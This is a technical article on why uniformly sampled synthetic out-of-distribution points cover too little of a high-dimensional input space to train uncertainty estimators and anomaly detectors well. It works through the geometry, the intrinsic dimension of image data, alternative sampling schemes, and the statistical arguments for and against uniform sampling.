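# Why uniform sampling of the input space fails as a source of out-of-distribution training points in high dimensions

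## Background: why uncertainty estimators are trained on invented inputs

A learned uncertainty estimator is a model, or part of one, trained to output how uncertain a prediction is. For example, a network that predicts house prices can have a second output for the width of the error bar. A network that classifies photographs outputs a probability for each class, and an even spread over the classes signals uncertainty. Users need these estimates most when an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data, such as a scan from a different hospital or a reading from a machine that has begun to fail.

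A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, such as a fair coin toss, and remains however much data is collected. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more. Uncertainty at out-of-distribution (OOD) points is mainly epistemic. A network can learn aleatoric uncertainty by fitting the scatter in its training data, but epistemic uncertainty is harder to learn because the training set contains no examples from regions without data.

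### What training leaves open

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower a loss that adds up the errors on the training points. An ordinary loss has no term for inputs far from all of these points. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) states this formally: training provides information about labels only inside the region that the data cover, yet at test time the model must make predictions everywhere. A weather chatbot, for example, must respond even to a question about football, and its response depends on how the fitted function happens to extrapolate. Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg point out in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) that an uncertainty estimate produced by a network extrapolates just as arbitrarily as any other network output.

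In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) compared six methods of estimating uncertainty on artificial data with two classes and two input coordinates, for which they knew the true class probabilities exactly. Four methods used neural networks: an ensemble (several networks trained separately, whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty), an ensemble with a loss that biases its members towards different classes, evidential deep learning (one network that outputs a distribution over class probabilities), and Monte Carlo dropout (one network run many times with random units switched off). The other two, a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, were Bayesian models without a fixed number of parameters. None of the four network methods trained on inputs from outside the data.

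Most of the data lay within 20 or 30 units of the origin, depending on the dataset. All six methods were reasonably well calibrated in that region, meaning that the probabilities they gave roughly matched how often each class occurred. Their results differed at test points 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units away. The networks mostly gave one class a probability close to 1, with an uncertainty close to 0. The Gaussian process gave probabilities near 0.5, with high uncertainty. The mixture model's uncertainty also remained high, but its probabilities moved towards 1 as the training set grew.

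Grefsrud and colleagues also searched over network sizes, learning rates and other settings to fix the networks, but high uncertainty on distant points came mainly from networks that had fitted the ordinary data badly. Replacing the activation function, the simple nonlinear step inside each unit, sometimes helped, but not reliably across datasets and amounts of data. The networks' extreme probabilities were almost exactly right in the outer tails of one dataset, so a high probability far from most of the data is not necessarily an error. However, the uncertainty did not reflect how little data supported that probability. The study covers three small synthetic datasets, and the researchers warn against generalising beyond them, although clean data with two coordinates is about as easy as the problem gets.

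There is a mathematical reason for this in the most common kind of network, which uses the ReLU activation function. ReLU outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A network built from such units divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region it computes a linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$, with one score per class. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020), which extends a 2019 result by Hein and colleagues, analyzes what happens to a point as one of its coordinates grows without limit. The point crosses a finite number of borders and then stays in one unbounded region. From there on, each class score rises or falls at a constant rate, provided that the matrix $V$ has no zero entries. The softmax, the last step of the classifier, exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one, so the probability of a single class tends to 1 if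 no two classes have the same slope. For example, if two classes start with equal scores and the lead of one grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, that lead is 10 after twenty units, and the leading class has a probability of 0.99995.

Their main theorem extends this to ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Four common measures of uncertainty, including the entropy of the averaged prediction and the variance between members, converge to fixed values as the point moves away. These values are not necessarily low, because members that have settled on different classes continue to disagree. In the toy example that accompanies the proof, an ensemble trained to keep its members diverse had much smaller regions of unwarranted certainty. The condition on $V$ can also fail, for instance where a class boundary runs parallel to an axis. More importantly here, the theorem describes a limit at infinity, but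 pixel values are bounded. The proof guarantees neither high nor low uncertainty within those bounds, so the reason to distrust the output far from the training data is simply that training never constrained it there.

### Training where there are no data

One response is to use a model whose uncertainty grows by construction with distance from the training data, as a Gaussian process does with a suitable kernel. Segonne and colleagues note that its predictions are often worse than a network's. They propose keeping the network and also training it where there are no data, which requires inventing inputs. An invented input used in training as an example of unfamiliar data is called a synthetic OOD point, and also a pseudo-input, artificial outlier or negative sample.

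Most methods of this kind minimise some version of a loss with two parts:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_n, y_n) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r\big(u_\theta(\tilde{x}_k)\big), \qquad \tilde{x}_k \sim q .$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, where the $x_n$ are the $N$ training inputs, the $y_n$ are their known answers, $\theta$ is the network's parameters, and $\ell$ is the error on one example. In the second term, $u_\theta(x)$ is the uncertainty that the model outputs at $x$, and the $\tilde{x}_k$ are $K$ synthetic OOD points drawn from a sampling distribution $q$. The penalty $r$ falls as the uncertainty rises, at least up to the desired level, so lowering the loss raises the uncertainty at these points. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to fitting the data.

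The choice of $r$ varies. In *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020) take $u$ to be the variance between ensemble members and subtract it from the loss. In *NOMU*, Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues (2021) give the network a separate uncertainty output and use $r(u) = e^{-cu}$ with a constant $c$, a penalty that has little effect once the uncertainty is high. They also add a term to the first part that pushes the uncertainty towards zero at the training points. Segonne and colleagues penalise the distance between the model's distribution over noise levels and a fixed prior, which pushes the uncertainty far from the data towards a definite level.

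A weight $\lambda$ near zero has almost no effect, while a very large one makes the model uncertain about everything. Jain and colleagues advise using the largest value that does not worsen predictions on held-out in-distribution data.

The sampling distribution $q$ determines where the network is trained to be uncertain. With many draws, the second part approaches $\lambda \int r(u_\theta(x))\,q(x)\,dx$, which weights each region by its probability under $q$. A region with probability $p$ receives about $pK$ of the $K$ points in a batch. If $pK$ is far below one, most batches contain no points from that region, and the output there can improve only if the network generalizes from other regions.

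The two main choices of $q$ are uniform sampling and local sampling. Uniform sampling draws points with equal probability density everywhere in the input box, which is the product of the allowed ranges of all the coordinates. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, the box is $[0,1]^{784}$. If a coordinate has no natural limits, its range can be set from the smallest and largest values in the data, usually with a margin. Local sampling makes synthetic OOD points by moving away from training points or by drawing just outside the region they occupy. These points are meant to cover the boundary region, just outside the training data, where an estimator's uncertainty has to rise from low to high.

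Uniform sampling is the obvious first choice because it is fast, needs no model of the data, and favours no particular guess about which unusual inputs will appear. Jain and colleagues justify this last property with a worst-case argument from information theory. Segonne and colleagues call it a strong assumption that uniform points can capture what lies outside the data. In their simple regression example, only points near the training data gave the extrapolation they wanted.

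### One dimension, with a gap

In one dimension, the input box might be the interval from 0 to 10, with training points spread from 1 to 4 and from 6 to 9. An estimator trained only on the first part of the loss learns low uncertainty at 4 and at 6. The smoothest curve between them stays low, so the model is likely to be confident in the middle of the gap, where there are no training points.

If we draw 30 points uniformly from the box, on average six fall in the gap, six in the two end pieces combined and eighteen among the training data. The chance that all 30 miss the gap is $0.8^{30}$, about one in 800. If the boundary region is everything within half a unit of a data stretch, an average of six points fall there too.

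Coverage is the share of the relevant OOD region that has a synthetic point within a stated distance. For the gap and a distance of half a unit, the expected coverage is $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or 96 per cent, and a second batch of 30 raises it to 99.8 per cent. The eighteen synthetic points among the data tend to raise uncertainty where it should be low, but the training points there counteract this through the first part of the loss. With a moderate $\lambda$, the uncertainty curve dips over the two stretches of data and rises everywhere else.

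Jain and colleagues ran a similar experiment, with a wavy function and training data from two separate intervals. In an ordinary ensemble, four small networks agreed by chance in a region to the left of the data, which Jain and colleagues call uncertainty collapse. An ensemble of 120 networks failed the same way. With the extra term and uniformly sampled points, four networks were enough to widen the error band in that region and in the gap between the intervals. The band stayed narrow near the data when the term's weight was 3, but was wide everywhere when the weight was 10, although predictions near the data remained accurate.

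Heiss and colleagues used eight training points and 128 artificial ones in one dimension, and found that an evenly spaced grid did about as well as random draws. In two dimensions they used 256 artificial points, though keeping the grid's spacing would have taken 128 squared, or 16,384. The sparser sample was enough because they drew new points at every training step, for a total of about 262,000 points over 1,024 steps.

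### Two uses, and more coordinates

Synthetic OOD points have two common uses. The first, described above, is to train an uncertainty output or an ensemble. The second is to train a detector, a classifier that separates real points from synthetic ones and whose output serves as an anomaly score. The same loss works for a detector if $u_\theta(x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ is synthetic. Its first part then penalises high values at real points, and its second part penalises low values at synthetic points.

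Sipple (2020), in *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling*, built such a detector for climate-control devices and power meters, and it was deployed on more than 15,000 of them. He draws the negative sample uniformly from a box set by the extremes of the data plus a small margin, and sets the sample's size by the ratio of invented to real points. He argues that uniform sampling works better in high dimensions because the normal data fill a smaller share of the box as dimensions are added, so an invented point rarely lands among them and the label "anomalous" is almost always correct.

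Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same shrinking share. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) states that classification against uniform points from a hypercube "quickly becomes ineffective in higher dimensions". *LUNAR* (2021), which describes a detector that trains on uniform and local negatives together, explains that many uniform points lie so far from the normal data that telling them apart is too easy, so the classifier learns little about where the border runs. Heiss and colleagues, whose method uses uniform points by default, also note that in high dimensions meaningful inputs often lie close to a data manifold, the low-dimensional surface near which real data such as photographs tend to lie, and that one may then prefer a $q$ concentrated around it. Another option is to sample in feature space, the space of a network's internal representations,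 instead of the raw input space.

Real inputs have many more coordinates than the example with the gap. A modest table of measurements has 20 columns, a small greyscale image has 784 pixels, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. The loss and the sampling rule can be used unchanged on such inputs. In the example, six of the 30 sampled points fell in the gap and six more in the boundary region. These proportions may not hold with more coordinates, and the usefulness of uniform sampling depends on how much they change.

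## Geometry: how little of a high-dimensional box a uniform sample reaches

In the one-dimensional example, the boundary region made up a fifth of the box and received a fifth of the draws. Now suppose the box has $d$ coordinates and the data occupy the same two stretches of each, which cover 60 per cent of its range. The data then fill a share $0.6^d$ of the box. A margin of half a unit around each stretch raises the 60 per cent to 80, so the boundary region's share is $0.8^d - 0.6^d$. This share rises from 20 per cent at $d = 1$ to 30 per cent at $d = 3$, because a point is outside the data if any one of its coordinates is outside the stretches. It then falls to 10 per cent at $d = 10$, 1.1 per cent at $d = 20$ and about two in ten billion at $d = 100$.

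Ten coordinates cause little difficulty in this example, but the example favors uniform sampling because it assumes that every combination of allowed values occurs in the data. In a real table, the columns constrain each other. For example, a motor that draws more current also runs hotter, so the data contain no cold motors at full load. The data therefore fill much less of the box than the ranges of the separate columns suggest.

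### Volumes and distances in the unit box

If we rescale every coordinate to run from 0 to 1, the input box becomes $[0,1]^d$, and the volume of a region equals the probability that a uniform draw falls in it.

A draw counts as close to a training point if it differs from that point by at most 0.1 in every coordinate. In each coordinate, the close values form an interval of length 0.2, or shorter if the point is near the end of the range. The coordinates of a draw are independent, so the chance that it is close to a given training point is at most $0.2^d$. With $n$ training points, the chance that it is close to any of them is at most $n \times 0.2^d$, since overlaps between their neighbourhoods can only lower it. For 1,000 training points, one close draw takes about 10,000 attempts at $d = 10$ and about $10^{11}$ at $d = 20$. Heiss and colleagues drew 262,000 artificial points over a training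 run in two dimensions. The same number of draws would yield at most about 27 close ones at $d = 10$, and a million runs of that size would yield at most about three at $d = 20$.

The tolerance of 0.1 is arbitrary, so we can instead calculate the smallest tolerance at which we would expect one close draw. With 1,000 training points and a million draws, it is 0.06 at $d = 10$, 0.18 at $d = 20$, 0.41 at $d = 100$ and 0.49 at $d = 784$. For a training point in the middle of the box, a tolerance of 0.5 covers the whole box.

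Covering the whole box is even harder. Dividing each coordinate into ten intervals of length 0.1 produces $10^d$ cells. A million draws can reach at most one cell in 10,000 at $d = 10$, and one in $10^{14}$ at $d = 20$. If each synthetic point covers everything within 0.1 of it in every coordinate, it covers a volume of at most $0.2^d$, so a million points cover at most about 10 per cent of the box at $d = 10$.

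Distances behave in a way that two or three dimensions do not prepare us for. If $x$ and $y$ are independent uniform draws, the squared difference in one coordinate has mean $1/6$, and its square has mean $1/15$. The variance of the squared difference is therefore $1/15 - 1/36 = 7/180$. Adding up $d$ independent coordinates gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = \frac{d}{6}, \qquad \mathrm{sd}\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = \sqrt{\frac{7d}{180}} .$$

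The standard deviation of the squared distance between two draws is 84 per cent of the mean at $d = 2$ but 4 per cent at $d = 784$. At $d = 784$, two draws are about 11.4 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Even the closest of a million draws to a typical point in the box is more than 10 away. Distances in a uniform sample therefore vary too little for an estimator to learn how uncertainty should rise with distance. Distances in real data can vary more, because related columns allow some records to be much closer together than others.

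A coordinate drawn uniformly is at least 0.05 from both ends of its range with probability 0.9. The probability that all $d$ coordinates are this far from the ends is $0.9^d$, so a share $1 - 0.9^d$ of draws lies within 0.05 of some face of the box. In a table with 20 columns, 88 per cent of uniform draws have at least one nearly extreme value. Draws are rarely near a corner, however, because that requires every coordinate to be near an end. At $d = 784$, a typical draw has about 78 coordinates within 0.05 of an end and about 706 in the interior.

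| $d$ | Chance of a draw close to a given training point (at most) | Draws per close draw, with 1,000 training points (at least) | Cells of side 0.1 | Squared distance between two draws (mean ± sd) | Share within 0.05 of a face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 1 | 100 | 0.33 ± 0.28 | 19% |
| 10 | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{4}$ | $10^{10}$ | 1.67 ± 0.62 | 65% |
| 20 | $1.0 \times 10^{-14}$ | $10^{11}$ | $10^{20}$ | 3.33 ± 0.88 | 88% |
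| 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{-70}$ | $8 \times 10^{66}$ | $10^{100}$ | 16.7 ± 2.0 | 99.997% |
| 784 | $1.0 \times 10^{-548}$ | $10^{545}$ | $10^{784}$ | 130.7 ± 5.5 | all but $10^{-36}$ |

### Why a uniform image looks like static

At $d = 784$, a draw is a greyscale image in which each pixel has an independent random brightness, and it looks like static on an untuned television. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, but two independent uniform pixels differ by less than 0.1 only 19 per cent of the time. A 28 by 28 image can be divided into 392 pairs of neighbours that share no pixels. The chance that at least four fifths of these pairs match to within 0.1 is below $10^{-148}$.

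Static also looks much the same from one image to the next. The average brightness of a uniform image is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so an image with an average of 0.3, which is ordinary for a photograph, lies 19 standard deviations away. Differences in brightness between large areas, such as the left and right halves, also vary little, because each area's brightness is an average over many pixels. Two uniform images therefore differ greatly in their individual pixels but hardly at all in their coarse features, which is mostly where unfamiliar photographs differ from familiar ones.

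Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, repeat an older argument that cites two facts as evidence for a data manifold. Random pixels rarely form a meaningful image, and each real image has close neighbours that small changes of contrast or brightness can reach. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, define the intrinsic dimension of a manifold as the number of free coordinates that describe a small patch of it. A sheet of paper in a room has intrinsic dimension 2, however we bend it.

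### Measuring the data manifold

Pope and colleagues estimated this number from distances between images. On a $k$-dimensional surface, the number of data points within a radius $r$ of a given point grows roughly as $r^k$, so the rate at which neighbours accumulate reveals $k$. If $T_j(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $j$th nearest neighbour, the estimate from $m$ neighbours is

$$\hat{k}(x) = \left[\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\ln\frac{T_m(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

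When the $m$th neighbour is hardly farther away than the first, as in a high-dimensional box, where distances bunch together, the logarithms are small and the estimate is high. To get one figure for a dataset, Pope and colleagues averaged the inverses of these estimates over its images and inverted the result. Using 3 to 20 neighbours, they obtained 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They obtained 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, whose small colour photographs have 3,072 values each, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose photographs have 150,528. As a check, they generated pictures of dogs with a network that had only ten free inputs, and the estimates settled near 10.

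These figures are probably too low. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) applied the nearest-neighbour method to two kinds of artificial image with a known dimension of 100 and got estimates between 34 and 40. Their own method uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. When a noisy image is close to the manifold, the model moves it in a direction almost perpendicular to the manifold. They collected these directions around one image, counted how many were independent, and subtracted that count from the number of pixels. This gave 98 for one kind of image and 100 for the other.

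On MNIST, the method estimated 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. Stanczuk and colleagues compared the result with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a small number of values and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at the nearest-neighbour method's estimates, and it levelled off only near the higher estimate.

Later work supports the criticism of the nearest-neighbour method but does not settle on a replacement. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) tested two such estimators on samples of 5,000 points from balls of known dimension, and found that they underestimated the dimension by more as it rose. The number of surrounding coordinates made little difference. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also treats estimates from one of these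 methods as lower bounds, but describes its samples as large enough to give reliable figures for natural images. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) developed a faster version of the diffusion method in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, but found that its estimates for natural images depend on the architecture of the diffusion model. They recommend it for ranking images by complexity, where the absolute number matters less.

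This disagreement matters little for uniform sampling. Suppose that the data vary freely along $k$ coordinates and stay constant in the other $d - k$. A uniform draw lands within 0.1 of this surface in every coordinate with probability at most $0.2^{d-k}$. For MNIST, this bound is about $10^{-539}$ if $k = 13$ and $10^{-442}$ if $k = 152$. The real manifold is curved and has more area than a flat slice through the box, which raises the probability, but even with $k = 152$ it would need roughly $10^{442}$ times the area to make such a draw likely. The bound depends only on $d - k$, the number of directions that lead away from the data, which is in the hundreds on every estimate.

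Pope and colleagues also trained classifiers on generated images that they resized from 16 to 256 pixels a side while holding the intrinsic dimension fixed. The number of training images needed for a given accuracy barely changed, even though the input box grew from 768 coordinates to 196,608. The extra coordinates need not make learning from the data harder, but sampling from the box requires a value for every one of them.

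### A learned space with an empty middle

Sampling in a compressed space helps only if the data fill that space. Schürholt, Giró-i-Nieto and colleagues (2022), in *Hyper-Representations as Generative Models*, provide an unusually clear case where the data do not. They trained 1,000 small digit classifiers and then an autoencoder that compressed each classifier's 2,464 weights into 700 numbers. The last compression step bounds every number between -1 and 1, so the learned space is a 700-dimensional box.

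The compressed classifiers all lay between 10 and 12 units from the centre of this box, on part of a spherical shell. A uniform draw has an expected squared distance of $700/3$ from the centre, so it typically lies about 15.3 units away, with a standard deviation of 0.26. The outer edge of the shell is therefore more than twelve standard deviations closer to the centre than a typical draw.

Moving the draws onto the shell would not have been enough, because the compressed classifiers also pointed in related directions. The cosine between two of them was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. The cosine between a uniform draw and any fixed direction is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The classifiers that Schürholt and colleagues decoded from uniform draws did no better than random guessing. They got better results by reducing the 700 numbers to three with a method that preserves neighbourhoods,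 drawing uniformly from the resulting cube and mapping the draws back. These classifiers beat random guessing on the digits before any further training, though methods that followed the distribution of the data more closely did better.

Schürholt and colleagues wanted working classifiers, so every draw outside the occupied region was a failure. Missing the data would suit someone who wanted synthetic OOD points, but the draws also missed the boundary region around the shell, which is a problem even for that purpose.

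### Replacing the box with a sphere

Tax and Duin (2001) tuned a detector that learns from normal examples alone, using the share of artificial outliers it accepted to estimate the volume it enclosed. In high dimensions, almost no outliers drawn from a box fell inside that volume, so the estimate was useless. In *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, they proposed replacing the box with a tighter container, a sphere fitted around the training data.

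The possible saving is large. The largest ball that fits inside the unit box has radius 0.5 and volume

$$V_d = \frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}\left(\frac12\right)^d,$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. It fills 79 per cent of the box at $d = 2$, 0.25 per cent at $d = 10$ and 0.0000025 per cent at $d = 20$. For data that form a round cloud of this size, a sphere avoids 99.75 per cent of the box at ten coordinates. Tax and Duin illustrated the difference with handwritten threes that they had reduced to about 30 coordinates. Box draws, converted back into images, had backgrounds in very different shades of grey, while draws from the sphere had dark backgrounds like those of the real digits.

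To sample uniformly from a ball, Tax and Duin draw a point from a Gaussian distribution, which favours no direction, and then change its length without turning it. For a ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions, the new length should be $R\,u^{1/d}$, where $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Even in a ball, most draws land near the surface when $d$ is large. Half of them lie beyond $0.93R$ at $d = 10$ and beyond $0.98R$ at $d = 30$. If the data occupy an inner ball with half the radius, only about one draw in a thousand reaches them at $d = 10$, and about one in a billion at $d = 30$.

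Some datasets also form a shell, as in the study of classifier weights. Uniform draws then have the right radius, but their directions don't match the data. At $d = 30$, the cosine between a draw and a given training direction has a standard deviation of only 0.18, so most draws are roughly at right angles to any particular training point and about $1.4R$ away from it.

A sphere can also be worse than a box. Because its radius is the same in every direction, a sphere that encloses a long, thin cloud of data also encloses a lot of empty space. If the data reach the corners of the unit box at $d = 10$, the sphere that encloses them has 249 times the volume of the box. Rescaling the columns to equal spread helps with some long clouds, but not with those that run diagonally because the columns are correlated. Tax and Duin concluded from their experiments that the sphere is workable up to about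 30 dimensions.

### Spreading the points more evenly

Independent draws crowd some regions and leave others empty, so a more orderly arrangement, such as the popular Latin hypercube sampling, would waste fewer points. To place $K$ points, this method divides each coordinate's range into $K$ equal strips and puts exactly one point in each strip, pairing the strips of different coordinates at random. In the one-dimensional example with 30 draws, six of the strips cover the gap, so exactly six points fall there instead of six on average.

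With many coordinates, this guarantee applies to each one separately. It ensures that the sample includes low, middling and high temperatures, and low, middling and high currents, but not that it includes every combination of the two. Each point of a Latin hypercube is, on its own, uniformly distributed over the box, so the expected number of points in any region is still $K$ times its volume, as for independent draws. If it takes about $10^{11}$ independent draws to expect one close to any of 1,000 training points at $d = 20$, it takes as many Latin hypercube points.

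More ambitious designs spread points evenly through the whole box, and we can calculate the most that this could gain. A regular grid with one point in each cell of side 0.1 needs $10^d$ points. Independent draws need more because they often land in cells that already have a point. To reach every cell, they need on average about 24 times as many points at $d = 10$ and about 47 times as many at $d = 20$. At $d = 10$, the grid therefore reduces the number of points from about $2.4 \times 10^{11}$ to $10^{10}$, which is still 10 billion. Even if we accept a tolerance of 0.1 instead of 0.05 around each point, any arrangement needs at least $5^d$ points to cover the box, which is about 10 million at $d = 10$ and 95 trillion at $d = 20$.

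Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, tried an even design of this kind. They drew many more uniform points than they needed, then repeatedly found the two closest together and discarded one of them until the desired number remained. This improved on independent draws, but they observed that it does not address the "vastness of space" in high dimensions. Most of the box is far from the data, so most points spread evenly across it are too. Their other remedy was to draw points inside small spheres centred on the training points, which abandons uniform sampling of the box.

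### Close draws and useful draws

These calculations count how often a draw lands near a training point, a surface or a cell, but they don't show that an uncertainty estimator needs such draws. A table with one entry per cell would need a draw in every cell, whereas training a network at one point changes its output at many others. A classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary can place it sensibly using points far from it on both sides. Davenport and colleagues themselves found that detectors trained against artificial points were generally more reliable than detectors trained on normal data alone, on five datasets with 2 to 20 coordinates.

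There is also evidence that a network's errors extend in many directions. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports that the region of inputs a network assigns to a concept has a far higher dimension than the set of natural images of that concept. The region leaves the data manifold in directions that real images never take, and an estimator would have to learn to be uncertain along them. Whether training on distant points would teach it this uncertainty depends on how it generalizes from them, which cannot be determined from volumes and distances alone.

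## Statistical theory: what an estimator can learn from uniform points

The case for uniform sampling is strongest when data are unlimited. Suppose we train a detector to separate real points from uniform ones. Let $p(x)$ be the density of the real data, $u(x)$ the density of the uniform distribution, and $c$ the number of synthetic points per real point. Near an input $x$, real points occur in proportion to $p(x)$ and synthetic points in proportion to $c\,u(x)$, so the share of real points there is

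$$s(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + c\,u(x)} .$$

The logistic loss, the usual loss for a two-class classifier, is lowest when the output equals this share everywhere. In the unit box $u(x) = 1$, so the output is one half exactly where $p(x) = c$, and we can recover the density at any input from $p = c\,s/(1-s)$. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *A loss framework for calibrated anomaly detection*, credit this observation to Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* and extend it to a wider family of losses.

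### The density-level argument

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, define a normal input as one where the data's density exceeds a chosen threshold. They prove that the best possible classifier accepts exactly these inputs if the threshold equals $c$. Drawing more synthetic points, or giving them more weight, therefore raises the density an input needs to count as normal. They also prove that as a classifier's error rate approaches the lowest possible, the region it accepts approaches the true region. A support vector machine, a classifier that fits a smooth border with a wide margin, achieves this for any data density as the numbers of real and synthetic points grow together. The proof holds in any number of dimensions.

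Drawing synthetic points from another density $q$ changes the target to $p/(p + cq)$, so the choice of $q$ helps define what counts as an anomaly. Under local sampling, both $p$ and $q$ can be zero far from the data, where the formula does not determine the output. The uniform density avoids this problem within the box because it is positive everywhere there. Steinwart and colleagues also warn that their justification covers only points drawn from the chosen reference distribution, and that artificial points generated in other ways may perform badly.

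Steinwart and colleagues tested the method with uniform points in 10 and 12 dimensions. The 10-dimensional test used 1,000 real points from a roughly Gaussian distribution and 2,000 uniform points. Their classifier came second to a fitted Gaussian for most thresholds, and clearly beat a one-class support vector machine, which trains on real points alone, at the lower thresholds. The 12-dimensional data described a computer's hourly outgoing network traffic. With 4,000 real and 10,000 uniform points, the classifier did about as well as a mixture of Gaussians and again beat the one-class machine. The test score also counted errors on uniform points, which they acknowledge may have penalised the one-class machine.

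Two limits apply however many synthetic points are drawn. The first is that the number of real points is fixed. Menon and Williamson note that the number of real samples needed to estimate a density without strong assumptions grows exponentially with the dimension. Without some smoothness, the same holds for finding the region where the density is above a threshold. Local sampling does not remove this limit. The second limit is specific to the uniform reference. Steinwart and colleagues measure the mismatch between the accepted region and the true one by its volume, and in high dimensions an accepted region can reach far beyond the data with almost no mismatch on this measure.

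### The minimax argument

Jain and colleagues justify uniform sampling differently, by assuming that nothing is known about which unfamiliar inputs will appear. Their method trains an ensemble by minimising

$$L_{\text{in}} - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\sigma^2_{\text{mod}}(x)\big],$$

the ordinary loss minus the weighted variance between the members' predictions. They choose the sampling distribution $Q$ to be as close as possible to the least favourable distribution $P$ of future OOD inputs. Their measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

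$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is zero if the two distributions agree and large if $P$ often produces inputs that are rare under $Q$. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat.

To prove this, suppose there are $N$ possible inputs. If $Q$ is uniform, the worst $P$ puts all its probability on one input, and the divergence is $\ln N$. Any other $Q$ gives some input a probability below $1/N$, and a $P$ concentrated on that input has a divergence above $\ln N$, so the uniform distribution has the smallest worst-case divergence. For continuous inputs, the theorem considers only distributions whose densities stay within fixed bounds, because otherwise $P$ could concentrate on ever smaller regions and the divergence would have no maximum. Jain and colleagues write out the discrete case and state that the continuous one is similar.

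Even the smallest worst-case divergence can be very large. A greyscale image with 784 pixels and 256 brightness levels has $256^{784}$ possible values, so the worst-case divergence is $784 \times \ln 256$, or about 4,347 nats. In that worst case, all future inputs are the same image, which a uniform draw produces with probability $e^{-4347}$. Dividing the unit box into cells of side 0.1 gives a smaller worst case of $2.3d$ nats, or 46 nats at $d = 20$, but hitting a given cell still takes $10^{20}$ draws on average. The theorem guarantees that no other distribution does better on its least favourable cell, but this is of little use if even the best distribution does badly there.

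The guarantee also weakens only slightly when some of the draws come from another distribution. Suppose half of the draws come from the uniform distribution and half from a local sampler. Every input then has at least half its uniform probability, so the divergence rises by at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, for any $P$. In the image example, the worst case goes from about 4,347 to at most 4,348 nats. If the future inputs follow the local sampler's distribution, the divergence falls to at most 0.69 nats. Even with one uniform draw in a hundred, the worst case rises by no more than 4.6 nats. The minimax argument is therefore a reason to include some uniform points, but hardly a reason to use only those. It also involves only the two distributions and no network, so it cannot be used to work out how training at one input affects the output at another.

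### A million points around a cube

Suppose the data fill a central cube of side 0.5 in the unit box, and we draw $m = 1{,}000{,}000$ uniform points. A central cube of side $s$ contains $m s^d$ of them on average, which equals one when

$$s = m^{-1/d}.$$

At $d = 2$ this side is 0.001, so uniform points are dense in both the data cube and its surroundings. At $d = 20$ it is 0.50, the same as the side of the data cube, and at $d = 100$ it is 0.87. The table lists this side, the expected number of points in a boundary region extending 0.05 beyond the data cube in every coordinate, and the KL divergence from the data to the uniform distribution. The divergence is $d \ln 2$ if the data are uniformly distributed in their cube.

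| $d$ | Side of the central cube expected to hold one point | Expected points in the boundary region | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 110,000 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 5,070 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 36 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.87 | $7 \times 10^{-17}$ | 69 |
| 784 | 0.98 | $10^{-168}$ | 543 |

In 10 dimensions, many points fall near the border, which fits the good results of Steinwart and colleagues in 10 and 12 dimensions. In 20 dimensions, there are only 36 such points to locate a border with 40 faces. In 100 dimensions, a classifier that accepts the central cube of side 0.5 makes no training errors. One that accepts the cube of side 0.8 almost certainly makes none either, although that cube has more than $10^{20}$ times the volume. We would need about $10^{22}$ draws to expect one point in the boundary region.

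A classifier can also separate the real training points from the uniform ones using just 30 of 100 coordinates. Suppose it accepts an input if the first 30 coordinates all lie in the middle half of their range. It accepts every real point, while a uniform point passes with probability $0.5^{30}$, so the chance that any of the million uniform points passes is below one in a thousand. If the coordinates are sensor readings, this classifier would miss every fault in the other 70 sensors.

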